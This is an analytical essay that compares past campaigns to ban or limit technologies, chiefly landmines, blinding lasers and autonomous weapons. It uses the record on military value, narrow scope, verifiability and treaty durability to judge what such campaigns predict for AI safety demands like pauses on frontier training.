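# Which technology campaigns won their demands, and what that predicts for AI safety campaigns

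## Campaign demands, their outcomes and the features compared

A technology campaign is an organised effort to make governments, companies or researchers ban, pause or limit a technology. The first large ones of the nuclear age began in the 1950s, when scientists, clergy and peace groups campaigned to stop hydrogen bomb tests. Later campaigns sought to restrict biological weapons, gene splicing, landmines, genetically modified crops and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A few of these efforts ended in treaties that most governments obey, while others drew enormous crowds but changed little about the technology.

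Campaigners now make similar demands about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People who expect such demands to succeed and people who expect them to fail usually cite different historical cases. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) noticed the same habit in the dispute over autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban pointed to chemical weapons and blinding lasers, while sceptics pointed to the crossbow and aerial bombardment, with little analysis of which precedent fitted.

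### Demands and goals

A demand is the specific act a campaign asks a named body to take. It is distinct from the campaign's goal, which is usually much larger, and from its message and tactics. For example, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), an American group founded in 1957, aimed to lower the danger of nuclear war. Its demand was that governments stop nuclear test explosions. In its early years its message focused on radioactive fallout and children's health, and its best-known tactic was the newspaper advertisement.

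In the early 1980s SANE, with the same goal, backed the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. This demand was much broader than the test ban. A government could grant the test ban in full, keep every warhead it owned and go on building more, whereas the freeze would have shut down whole weapons programmes. The two efforts can be compared only by their demands, because both fell equally short of SANE's goal of ending the danger of nuclear war.

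Some campaigns demand a moratorium, a temporary halt with or without stated conditions for ending it. Others demand a preemptive ban, which takes effect before the technology is in general use.

### Adoption, restraint and durability

Writers on arms control disagree about what success means. Crootof counts a ban as successful when it is "both enacted and effective" at limiting use of the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judge success by whether states hold back, and conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether they do. They count it as a success that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. This would not meet Crootof's definition, because no ban was enacted.

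It is better to judge adoption, restraint and durability separately. Adoption means that a body with the power to do so accepts the demand as a treaty, law, rule or public commitment. Restraint means that behaviour changes as the campaign demanded, whether or not such a body accepted the demand. Durability means that both adoption and restraint last when circumstances change, for example when the threat of war grows.

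Many cases pass one test and fail another. The powers at the Hague peace conference of 1899 adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but they gave up very little, since balloons were poor bombers. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities from the air. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did much better, holding the two superpowers to strict limits on missile defences for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Poison gas is harder to classify. The pre-war prohibition covered gas released from projectiles, so when Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, it did what the prohibition was meant to prevent without technically violating the wording.

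Scharre and Lamberth treat success in restraining weapons as a matter of degree, and point out that even the bans on chemical and biological weapons have had violators. A ban may work for most governments in peacetime but not for the two or three that are fighting, so a verdict on whether it worked needs a date and a list of the parties it covers.

Even when a demand passes all three tests, it may have been met for reasons unrelated to the campaign. In the First World War, fear for its own soldiers was enough to make Germany withdraw its sawback bayonet, which had a serrated edge for cutting wood, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing men caught with one. The United States gave up its biological weapons research after concluding that such weapons had limited military use, so it is uncertain how much the scientists who had petitioned against them contributed.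 Crediting a campaign requires knowing the deciding body's position beforehand, what it did afterwards, and whether the record gives some reason to think that the campaign changed its position, rather than cost, a rival's conduct or a change of government. A campaign may also deserve credit for only some of the progress towards its demand. Governments widely accept that campaigners put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda in 2013, but that is still far from securing a treaty.

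### The cases and the forum many of them share

Eight campaigns since the 1950s made demands specific enough to check. The dates are those of the demand.

| Date | Demand | Body addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | End nuclear test explosions by international agreement | The nuclear powers and the United Nations |
| 1967 | Renounce first use of chemical and biological weapons, and review policy on both | The US president |
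| 1974 | Defer certain gene-splicing (recombinant DNA) experiments until the hazards are better understood | Molecular biologists worldwide |
| 1980 | Halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons on both sides | The US and Soviet governments |
| 1986 | Prohibit laser weapons that blind people | Governments |
| 1992 | Ban the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines | Governments |
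| Late 1990s | Stop approving genetically modified crops, and stop selling food made from them | European governments and supermarket chains |
| 2013 | Ban autonomous weapons before they come into general use | Governments |

The wording of the last of these comes from a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* reported at the time that the coalition wanted urgent action to "preemptively ban lethal robot weapons" able to select and attack targets without any human intervention.

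The demands on lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons all went through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. It has separate protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. The convention has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

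The review conference of November 2026 showed the rule at work. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia had already disrupted the week by blocking the agenda on the Monday. It then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

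A treaty is hard to adopt in a forum that requires consensus, but any treaty adopted there has the agreement of the states that own the weapon. Campaigners who lose patience can move to another forum, as the landmine campaign did after 1996. In its new process, two thirds of the participating states could carry a decision, and only governments that supported a ban had a full vote. Such rules make a treaty much easier to adopt, but the weapon's main producers and users may ignore it, and Crootof doubts that such a ban could be called successful. Changing forums therefore moves the difficulty from adopting a treaty to restraining those states, and does not necessarily reduce it.

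### Where the features come from

Several scholars have used the historical record to study which weapons states will agree to limit. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined cases from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons and identified six criteria. The first is effectiveness, since states have rarely given up a weapon that can win a war or reach enemies they could not otherwise reach. Novelty has not consistently predicted whether states accept limits. Deployment makes a ban harder because armies resist losing weapons they have already bought and trained with, although the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions still made progress. Medical compatibility means that field hospitals can treat the wounds. Armies have kept weapons that cause ordinary trauma and have been more willing to give up those whose wounds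 are hard for surgeons to treat. Disruptiveness is the threat a weapon poses to whoever currently dominates the battlefield, and it provokes attempts at regulation that nearly always fail. Notoriety is public revulsion, which a patient campaign can build.

Watts cautions that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon. He also accepts that a weapon can be hard to ban but still possible to restrict. For example, the CCW restricts the use of incendiaries where civilians are concentrated but leaves them lawful against enemy troops.

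Crootof looked only at bans and found eight factors. Two concern the weapon's harm (whether it causes superfluous injury and whether it is inherently indiscriminate), and two concern its usefulness (whether it is ineffective and whether other means exist to do the same job). The other four are a clear and narrowly tailored prohibition, earlier regulation of the same or a similar weapon, public concern with active civil society groups, and sufficient commitment by states. She does not say how much weight each should have. She writes that advocates of nearly all modern bans claim superfluous injury, but that the claim does not significantly raise the odds of success, and that even near-universal agreement that a weapon is indiscriminate does not guarantee a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth give the two harm factors more weight when they summarise her as finding that weapons with these traits are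 more likely to be banned.

State commitment has a different problem, which is that it comes too late to be much use as a predictor. Crootof calls it the best indicator of a ban's success, and no doubt it is, because a state firmly committed to a ban has more or less adopted it already. A usable substitute is the number of producers and users of the weapon that have publicly backed the demand before talks begin.

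Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and sorted the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which may come from the injuries it inflicts, its indiscriminate effects or the instability it creates. In their view, military value explains why states have mostly controlled the use of chemical weapons but have not come near abolishing nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. Feasibility covers whether states can agree on a clear line, comply with it and verify that others comply, and how many states must take part. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high.

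Unlike the writers above, who start from the weapon, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, political scientists who study activist networks across borders, start from the campaign's issue. *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports Keck and Sikkink's claim that campaigns do particularly well on two kinds of issue: bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially where a short causal chain runs from the cause to the injury, and legal equality of opportunity. Part of their evidence is that many of the same activists worked against slavery, for women's suffrage and for temperance, and only the temperance campaign never reached an international tipping point. As a counterargument, Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Richard Price, who holds that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many others and yet were uniquely prohibited. If Price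 is right, the amount of bodily harm cannot explain why chemical weapons were singled out.

### Checking the features before the outcome

These features are all easy to misuse in hindsight, as explanations of the chemical weapons ban show. Watts says the weapons never offered enough advantage for anyone to regard them as effective, and that this helps to explain the ban. Scharre and Lamberth say the weapons have real value, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, and that states gave them up anyway. Crootof reports the first view and, a page later, treats the weapons as proof that states can ban something useful. A feature explains nothing if it can be given either value once the outcome is known, so each one needs a test that an observer could apply on the day of the demand.

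Military value is the advantage a state believes it would lose by giving up a weapon or technology. Evidence of that belief includes war plans, procurement budgets, numbers in service, and statements commanders made before a ban was under discussion. The assessment should also cover substitutes, because a state may lose little by giving up a very effective weapon if another one does the same job.

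Narrowness is how small and clearly bounded the forbidden thing is, and how much is left permitted. To test the boundary, one can ask two people who know the field to sort existing equipment into allowed and forbidden under the proposed text. If they disagree often, the boundary is poor. One can then list what a party could still do after signing. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on a weapon have generally held better than rules allowing it in some circumstances. This is consistent with narrowness being helpful if narrowness refers to the kind of thing forbidden rather than the occasions for using it. A ban on all use of a small, well-defined class of weapon is narrow in this sense.

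Verifiability is how well others can tell whether a party is complying without requiring it to reveal more than it will accept. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the trade-off: the openness that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. Judging verifiability means asking what outsiders would see if a party cheated, and what else they would learn by looking. Formal inspection is not always necessary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because governments assumed they could watch one another build battleships.

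The ability to comply can be tested in a similar way, by imagining an officer obeying the rule in combat. Early in the twentieth century, the law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany initially tried to follow this rule in the First World War, but doing so exposed its submarines even to lightly armed merchant ships. Someone who had thought through the procedure beforehand might have predicted this.

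Testing Keck and Sikkink's claim means counting the steps between the technology and an injured person, and checking whether such people already exist and can speak. Polls, petitions and election results measure public support, as long as they date from before the decision. The number of parties needed is the number that could build or use the technology at the time. Many Cold War treaties needed two parties, which Scharre and Lamberth think helps explain why those treaties could have such complicated rules.

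The weapons literature has a gap because it mostly assumes that states hold the technology and must give it up. In 1974 a fairly small community of biologists had to stop gene splicing, and supermarkets could refuse to stock modified crops whatever the ministry said. So the list should also include whether the researchers doing the work consent to the limit, and whether someone sympathetic to the campaign, or open to pressure from it, controls the markets and sites the technology depends on. Both can be checked early by listing who would have to stop and who pays, supplies or hosts them.

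Forecasts made this way are rare, but there are two for autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined Watts's criteria with her own into a list of twelve and found that only one, civil society engagement, favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found indications both for and against a ban and judged it unlikely that states would agree to a specific and widely ratified treaty in the "immediate future". He gave no date, so it is hard to say when his forecast would have been proved wrong.

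## Military value: the campaign against landmines

Sceptics of arms control often argue that states give up only the weapons they do not need. The anti-personnel mine is a fair test of this claim, because armies had recorded its value before anyone proposed a ban. The mine is a small explosive charge, buried or laid on the ground, that goes off when a person steps on or touches it. Until the early 1990s most armies regarded it as efficient and indispensable, taught its use as routine doctrine and stockpiled tens of millions.

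The military argument for mines has changed little since. The US Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set it out in a December memorandum. Mines stop an attacker from outflanking a defending unit, slow the attack, and steer it towards ground where the defender can concentrate its fire. They also save soldiers and ammunition. Armies lay anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to keep enemy engineers from lifting the larger mines by hand.

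### How campaigners attacked the belief

The campaign began with reports and appeals from organisations that worked among the injured: Asia Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children. In 1992 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which grew to more than a thousand organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which treats the wounded in war zones and usually deals with governments in private, took part in a public campaign for the first time. In February 1994 its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a worldwide ban.

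Field hospitals supplied the most important evidence. Until the ICRC and the other groups collected and published hospital data, few people outside the affected countries knew how many victims there were or how widely they were spread. Photographs of amputees showed the public individual victims. Campaigners then added up the costs that continue after a war, such as clearing the ground, abandoning farmland, fitting artificial limbs and supporting survivors who can no longer earn a living. They also likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, arguing that both kill indiscriminately and in large numbers. Some of their claims went beyond the evidence, as when they presented civilians as the most likely victims despite some data to the contrary.

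Evidence of harm does not rebut a general's claim that mines save soldiers' lives, so the ICRC commissioned a study of whether they work. Paddy Blagden, the retired brigadier who wrote it, had spent 34 years in the British Army as a Royal Engineer and had worked in humanitarian mine clearance since 1991. In *Anti-personnel Landmines*, Blagden (2004) described this career as a move from "teaching how useful mines are to advising you not to use them".

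The study reviewed the use of mines in conflicts since 1940 by professional armies, insurgents and forces fighting insurgents. According to the summary in the ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, those who laid the mines had rarely followed international law, and the mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities. Senior commanders from several countries unanimously endorsed these conclusions at a meeting in Geneva in February 1996. Ten officers from eight countries reviewed the study in 2004, during a summit in Nairobi. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, they reaffirmed its conclusions and considered the use of the mines "not justifiable under any circumstances".

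The study has several weaknesses. Its measure, the outcome of a war, is very demanding. A minefield might hold up an attack for an hour and save a platoon without affecting who wins, and all the benefits in the US memorandum are local in this way. A review of past wars also cannot show how the same battles would have gone without mines. The ICRC was hardly a neutral sponsor, since it had called for a ban two years before it published the study. The officers who endorsed the findings did not commit their governments. The 2004 group included officers from Ukraine, which has since used the mines, and from the United States, which has since supplied them.

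Armies also considered the military value of anti-personnel mines an open question. Nearly two years after the treaty was signed, Friesen (1999), a study for the Canadian defence department, still called it a dilemma to determine whether the mines have a significant effect on a modern battlefield, and aimed to measure what land forces would lose without them. Defenders of mines can now point to the Russian minefields that slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Those fields mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines, which the treaty permits, so they do not show how much the anti-personnel mines contributed.

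A brigadier's opinion that mines did not decide battles was useful to a defence minister under public pressure in 1996, whether or not it was true of every battle. It allowed the minister to support a ban without appearing to sacrifice the country's soldiers.

### The Ottawa process

Campaigners first took their demand to the CCW. At France's request, a conference to review the convention met in 1995 and 1996. The United States, Russia and China led the talks, and NGOs could attend the main sessions only as accredited members of government delegations. From outside, the ICBL published lists praising the governments that backed a ban and shaming those that opposed it.

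In May 1996 the conference adopted an amended protocol that regulated anti-personnel mines without banning them. It distinguished "dumb" mines, which can stay live indefinitely, from "smart" ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves. An army that scattered mines from aircraft or artillery had to use smart ones that ordinary detectors could find. It also had to keep records of its minefields, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and deal with the mines once the fighting ended.

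By then several governments had gone further on their own. The United States had suspended exports in 1992, and Belgium had adopted the first national ban. In October 1996 Canada brought sympathetic governments together in Ottawa, and at the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

The rules of entry were a major reason the negotiations succeeded. Only declared supporters of a ban had full voting rights, so the delegates had to negotiate only its terms, which a two-thirds majority could settle. Other governments could only observe, as the NGOs did. China, India and Russia stayed away. The remaining governments worked on the text at meetings in several capitals, while regional conferences brought in more supporters.

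The United States did take part, but it asked for exceptions. President Clinton had been an early advocate of a ban, but American commanders wanted to keep mines in South Korea because a large North Korean army was stationed close to Seoul. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the US delegation requested an exemption for Korea, a delay before the ban applied, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines packaged with its anti-tank mines.

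In the CCW the United States could have blocked any text without these changes, but in Oslo it had to persuade delegations that had already committed to a complete ban. They also had reason to object to the exemption, because other governments with dangerous borders could have claimed it too, and the treaty would then have bound only states that had no use for mines. The delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.

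More than 120 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. The treaty entered into force in 1999. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members must also destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land and assist victims.

### Effects on members and non-members

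This process partly selected governments that valued mines least, since the largest military powers stayed out. Even so, the members gave up weapons they had paid for and planned to use. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual report, 94 of them have finished destroying their stocks, a total of over 55 million mines. But Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and both still held mines in 2025.

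Production and trade fell as well. More than fifty states once made anti-personnel mines, but Landmine Monitor now lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. The other eight are listed because they have not promised to stop permanently. Open trade between states has almost disappeared, although Iran advertised mines for export in the year before the report.

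The United States did not join the treaty, insisting that it needed the mines, but it largely behaved like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) notes that it did not produce new mines, used them only in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none to other countries until 2024. It also gave more money than any other government to humanitarian mine clearance. The treaty probably contributed to this restraint by making the weapon disreputable. The United States also gave up fairly little, since it fought no war in Korea in those years and had plenty of other weapons for the wars it did fight. In contrast, Russia and Myanmar, two non-members at war, have used mines extensively.

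Casualty figures are a less direct measure, because they also include people injured by unexploded shells and bombs, and because a mine can injure someone decades after a soldier laid it. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose again. Armed groups that make their own mines account for a large part of the recent harm. Of the 6,279 casualties that Landmine Monitor recorded for 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. The factory-made total was three times that of 2020 and the highest since 2011.

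The 2026 edition counted 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths. About 84% of the casualties were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, so two countries that never joined the treaty accounted for half the world total. Syria's number rose by more than 50%, largely because people returned to mined land after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. The increase therefore does not show that members were breaking the ban, but other evidence shows that the ban was weakening.

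### The withdrawals

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. All five governments gave formal notice between late June and late August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025 and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

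All five countries border Russia, and all gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving the treaty. They seem to want the mines as well as the freedom to have them. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland intend to make millions of them.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is in an armed conflict. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The other members rejected the move that December at their meeting in Geneva, which Ukraine did not attend, but they could do little more. The meeting's final report expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, wording that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama,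 considered too weak. Landmine Monitor had reported growing signs of Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, and its 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using the mines.

The rule against leaving in wartime is meant to keep members bound when they are most tempted to use mines, but it may also have encouraged governments that fear an invasion to leave early, before a war prevents them from leaving, as it has Ukraine.

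The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals and has 162 now. The drop is smaller than the number of departures because Lebanon joined in the meantime. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, praised Lebanon for joining despite grave security threats.

US restraint has weakened too. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, as an exception to its own policy. Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, argued that the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russian advance (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). In December 2025 his successor, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the Biden policy, which had confined American use to the Korean peninsula. In his memorandum, Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" and ordered a new policy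 with no geographic limits.

Until Hegseth signs that policy, interim rules let regional commanders authorise mines anywhere in the world in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them if they don't. The Department of War argues that such mines pose no long-term danger to civilians, but Fahad Ahmed, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says there is "no such thing as a 'safe' anti-personnel mine". The Ottawa Convention bans mines with these features too.

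### Whether perceived value decides durability

The withdrawals fit the sceptic's claim well. War with Russia had become more likely, while the mines had not changed since the 1990s and nobody had overturned the 1996 study. Finland and Poland had also been late to accept the ban. They became full members only in 2012, when a Russian attack on either looked remote and mines seemed to offer little, and they left once mines seemed more useful.

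The level of threat explains other cases less well. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, and Lebanon joined at a dangerous time. US policy has depended on the president as well as the threat. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, and Donald Trump lifted that limit in January 2020, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts. Joe Biden restored it in June 2022, four months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Threat alone doesn't explain why the United States loosened its policy before the invasion and tightened it afterwards.

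Campaigners reply that the governments now returning to mines are mistaken about their military value. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025), by two ICRC specialists, argues that newer technology and the way armies now fight have greatly reduced the mines' military relevance. The ICRC's favourite examples come from Iraq. It says Iraq laid nearly 9 million mines in the 1991 Gulf War, expecting them to delay the enemy for days, but that coalition forces got through in hours. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) gives a similar account of the minefields around Baghdad in 2003. Lex International's report, which the newsletter spoileralerts introduced in *Withdrawal symptoms*, makes the more cautious claim that the mines' military utility is unproven.

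The Iraqi examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because in both wars the attacker was an American-led coalition with command of the air and modern breaching equipment. Finland and Poland are preparing for a different attacker, and they may be content with a delay of a few hours if it gives their artillery time to fire. The examples do show that a minefield alone cannot stop a well-equipped army, but few officers would claim that it can.

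Campaigners also argue that the laws of war exist to restrain governments that feel threatened, so a threat cannot justify setting those laws aside. This argument does not depend on whether mines work. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) rejects the idea that security needs can override humanitarian law, "however exceptional the circumstances". Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) urged the remaining members to condemn the withdrawals loudly, presumably to deter other governments from following. The campaigners' argument is a good one about how states should behave, but five states have withdrawn anyway.

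Even if the campaigners are right that mines are useless, they have not refuted the claim about durability, because a government that believes it needs mines may still leave the treaty to get them. The sceptic's original claim is nevertheless too strong, since dozens of governments gave up a weapon their armies had considered indispensable, and most of them have kept to the ban for more than two decades. The record supports a narrower claim, that a ban on a weapon armies value is least secure among members that expect to be invaded. In the five states that left, the campaign had probably won agreement to the ban without convincing officers that mines were useless, because officers who believed that would have had little reason to want them back when the threat grew.

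## Narrow scope: blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Armies that would never give up a whole technology may still agree to give up a small part of it. Two campaigns in the CCW help show how much a narrow scope matters, because both sought a preemptive ban and both needed every participating government to agree. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and the CCW adopted one in 1995. Campaigners began demanding a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, and by November 2026 they had obtained only a promise of further talks.

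### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies became interested in lasers in the mid-1960s, and about thirty countries went on to explore military uses for them. A laser beam is silent, travels in a straight line at the speed of light, and needs power but no ammunition. Soldiers use lasers to measure distances, mark targets for guided weapons, communicate, and simulate gunfire in training. A stronger beam can also burn out a tank's optical sensors while leaving the tank otherwise intact, and it may blind a crew member who is looking through the sight. Some officers considered blinding acceptable or even desirable because it disabled enemy soldiers without killing them.

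Diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, at a conference on the laws of war, but only as one of many future weapons. The lasers seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already burned people in Vietnam. By 1986 the technology had advanced, and Sweden and Switzerland raised blinding lasers as a separate issue at an international Red Cross conference.

The ICRC took up the cause of banning blinding lasers in 1989. It relied on expertise and made little attempt to rouse the public or shame governments. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of specialists on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects of the weapon, and the participants supported a ban. The case for a ban rested on the severity of the injury. Surgeons could not repair the damage, and no prosthesis could replace the lost sight. A blinded soldier would instantly lose the sense that supplies an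 estimated 80 to 90 per cent of sensory stimulation, and would probably suffer depression and isolation. Governments would have to support blinded veterans for decades.

The obvious objection to banning blinding lasers, that blinding a soldier is kinder than killing him, assumes that armies would blind people they would otherwise have killed. An army with both lasers and rifles could blind some soldiers and shoot others. The weapon was unfamiliar, but people could imagine being blind, which helped the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argue for the ban.

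Human Rights Watch, Pax Christi and Physicians for Social Responsibility joined the campaign, and France and Sweden pressed for a conference to review the CCW. The United States, which had opposed a ban, became one of its main supporters. On 1 September 1995, a few weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, the Defense Department renounced the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but called other lasers vital to its forces. Self-interest probably played a part. China had begun to market a portable laser, the ZM-87, partly for injuring eyes, and it could have been used against American pilots and gunners.

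### What Protocol IV forbids and what it leaves legal

The delegates in Vienna disagreed about what to forbid. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, so that deliberately blinding a soldier would be illegal whatever laser was used. The United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently. The two sides settled the matter in a closed meeting, where the American view prevailed. In October 1995 the conference adopted the result as Protocol IV to the CCW.

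The central prohibition takes up one sentence of Article 1, and its reach depends on four phrases.

| Wording | Effect | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| "specifically designed" | The test is the purpose for which engineers built the weapon | Range-finders, target markers and anti-sensor lasers, even if they sometimes blind people |
| "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions" | An army cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second job | Lasers with several functions, none of which is blinding |
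| "permanent blindness" | The loss of sight must be incurable and leave vision below 20/200 with both eyes, so that the person sees less at 20 feet than a normal eye sees at 200 | Dazzlers, which overwhelm the eye for a short time, and weapons that do less serious lasting damage |
| "unenhanced vision" | The ban protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses | Lasers that blind only people looking through binoculars or magnifying sights |

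Article 1 also bans transferring these weapons to anyone. The protocol does not cover developing, producing or stockpiling them, so a member could lawfully keep blinding lasers as long as it did not use them. Article 2 obliges members to take feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers, for example by training their troops. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. An army may therefore fire a laser at a tank's sight even though a gunner may be looking through it.

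The narrower American wording probably won because nothing could pass without the governments that owned the most lasers, and it let them keep almost everything they used. Under the French and German proposal, any soldier blinded by a laser could have been evidence of a crime, and the verdict would have depended on what the person aiming it had intended. Armies with many range-finders and target markers would have had to answer such accusations after every battle. A rule about design avoids this, because lawyers can apply it to a weapon's specification before the army buys it. The French and German proposal had one real advantage, since it would clearly have covered a soldier who turned an ordinary range-finder on someone's eyes.

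The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than a hundred states have joined it. No state is confirmed to have used a laser designed to blind people permanently in war, and China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000. States still use weaker lasers, which the protocol's wording allows. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese forces in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and slightly injuring the eyes of two airmen. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. China disputed both accounts, and neither incident would breach the protocol unless the lasers were designed to blind permanently.

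This is a good record of restraint, but it doesn't show that narrowness alone was the cause. Once armies could keep their anti-sensor lasers, a weapon that only blinded people had little military value, because a soldier with a clear line to an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. States gave up so little because the ban was worded narrowly, so in this case narrowness and low military value are almost the same thing.

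### Autonomy as a function

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon entered American military doctrine in 2012, and the ICRC and the campaigners later adopted much the same one. By this definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does at a given moment, which can change. A drone may need an operator's approval for each attack on one mission and none on the next. It may also navigate by itself while a person decides when to fire. Engineers can add autonomy to a drone, a ship's gun or a submarine, often with software alone.

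Some weapons have chosen and attacked targets on their own for years. The Phalanx gun, which defends warships, can choose and shoot at incoming missiles in its automatic mode because a human operator would be too slow. The Israeli Harpy drone circles for hours and dives onto a radar when it detects the radar's signal. A ban on all such weapons would cover both, so exempting them would require another way to distinguish the weapons that trouble campaigners.

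Experts would therefore often disagree about which existing equipment a ban would forbid. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, point out that some guided weapons arguably select their own targets after a person has launched them. The British government at the time counted only systems with advanced cognitive abilities as autonomous, which would probably have excluded everything in service. Horowitz and Macdonald add that governments could agree to ban landmines before defining them, but that the possible category of autonomous weapons is so broad that a definition would almost certainly have to come first.

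Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Mines tear off feet and legs, and blinding lasers destroy sight, so campaigners could show the public what each weapon did or ask people to imagine it. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as a remote-controlled one, so survivors and their doctors usually couldn't tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but it makes the weapons sound like science fiction and helps opponents call the talks premature. Blinding lasers had a similar image problem in the 1970s.

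Autonomous weapons had caused no known casualties when Horowitz and Macdonald wrote, which they considered a serious obstacle to building public support. The obstacle is smaller now. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) refers to reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones that can strike targets independently have been used in a few conflict zones, though not on a wide scale. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), which reports that figure, describes the drones as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely. Campaigners can therefore trace far fewer deaths to autonomy than to drones in general.

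### Rosert and Sauer's advice

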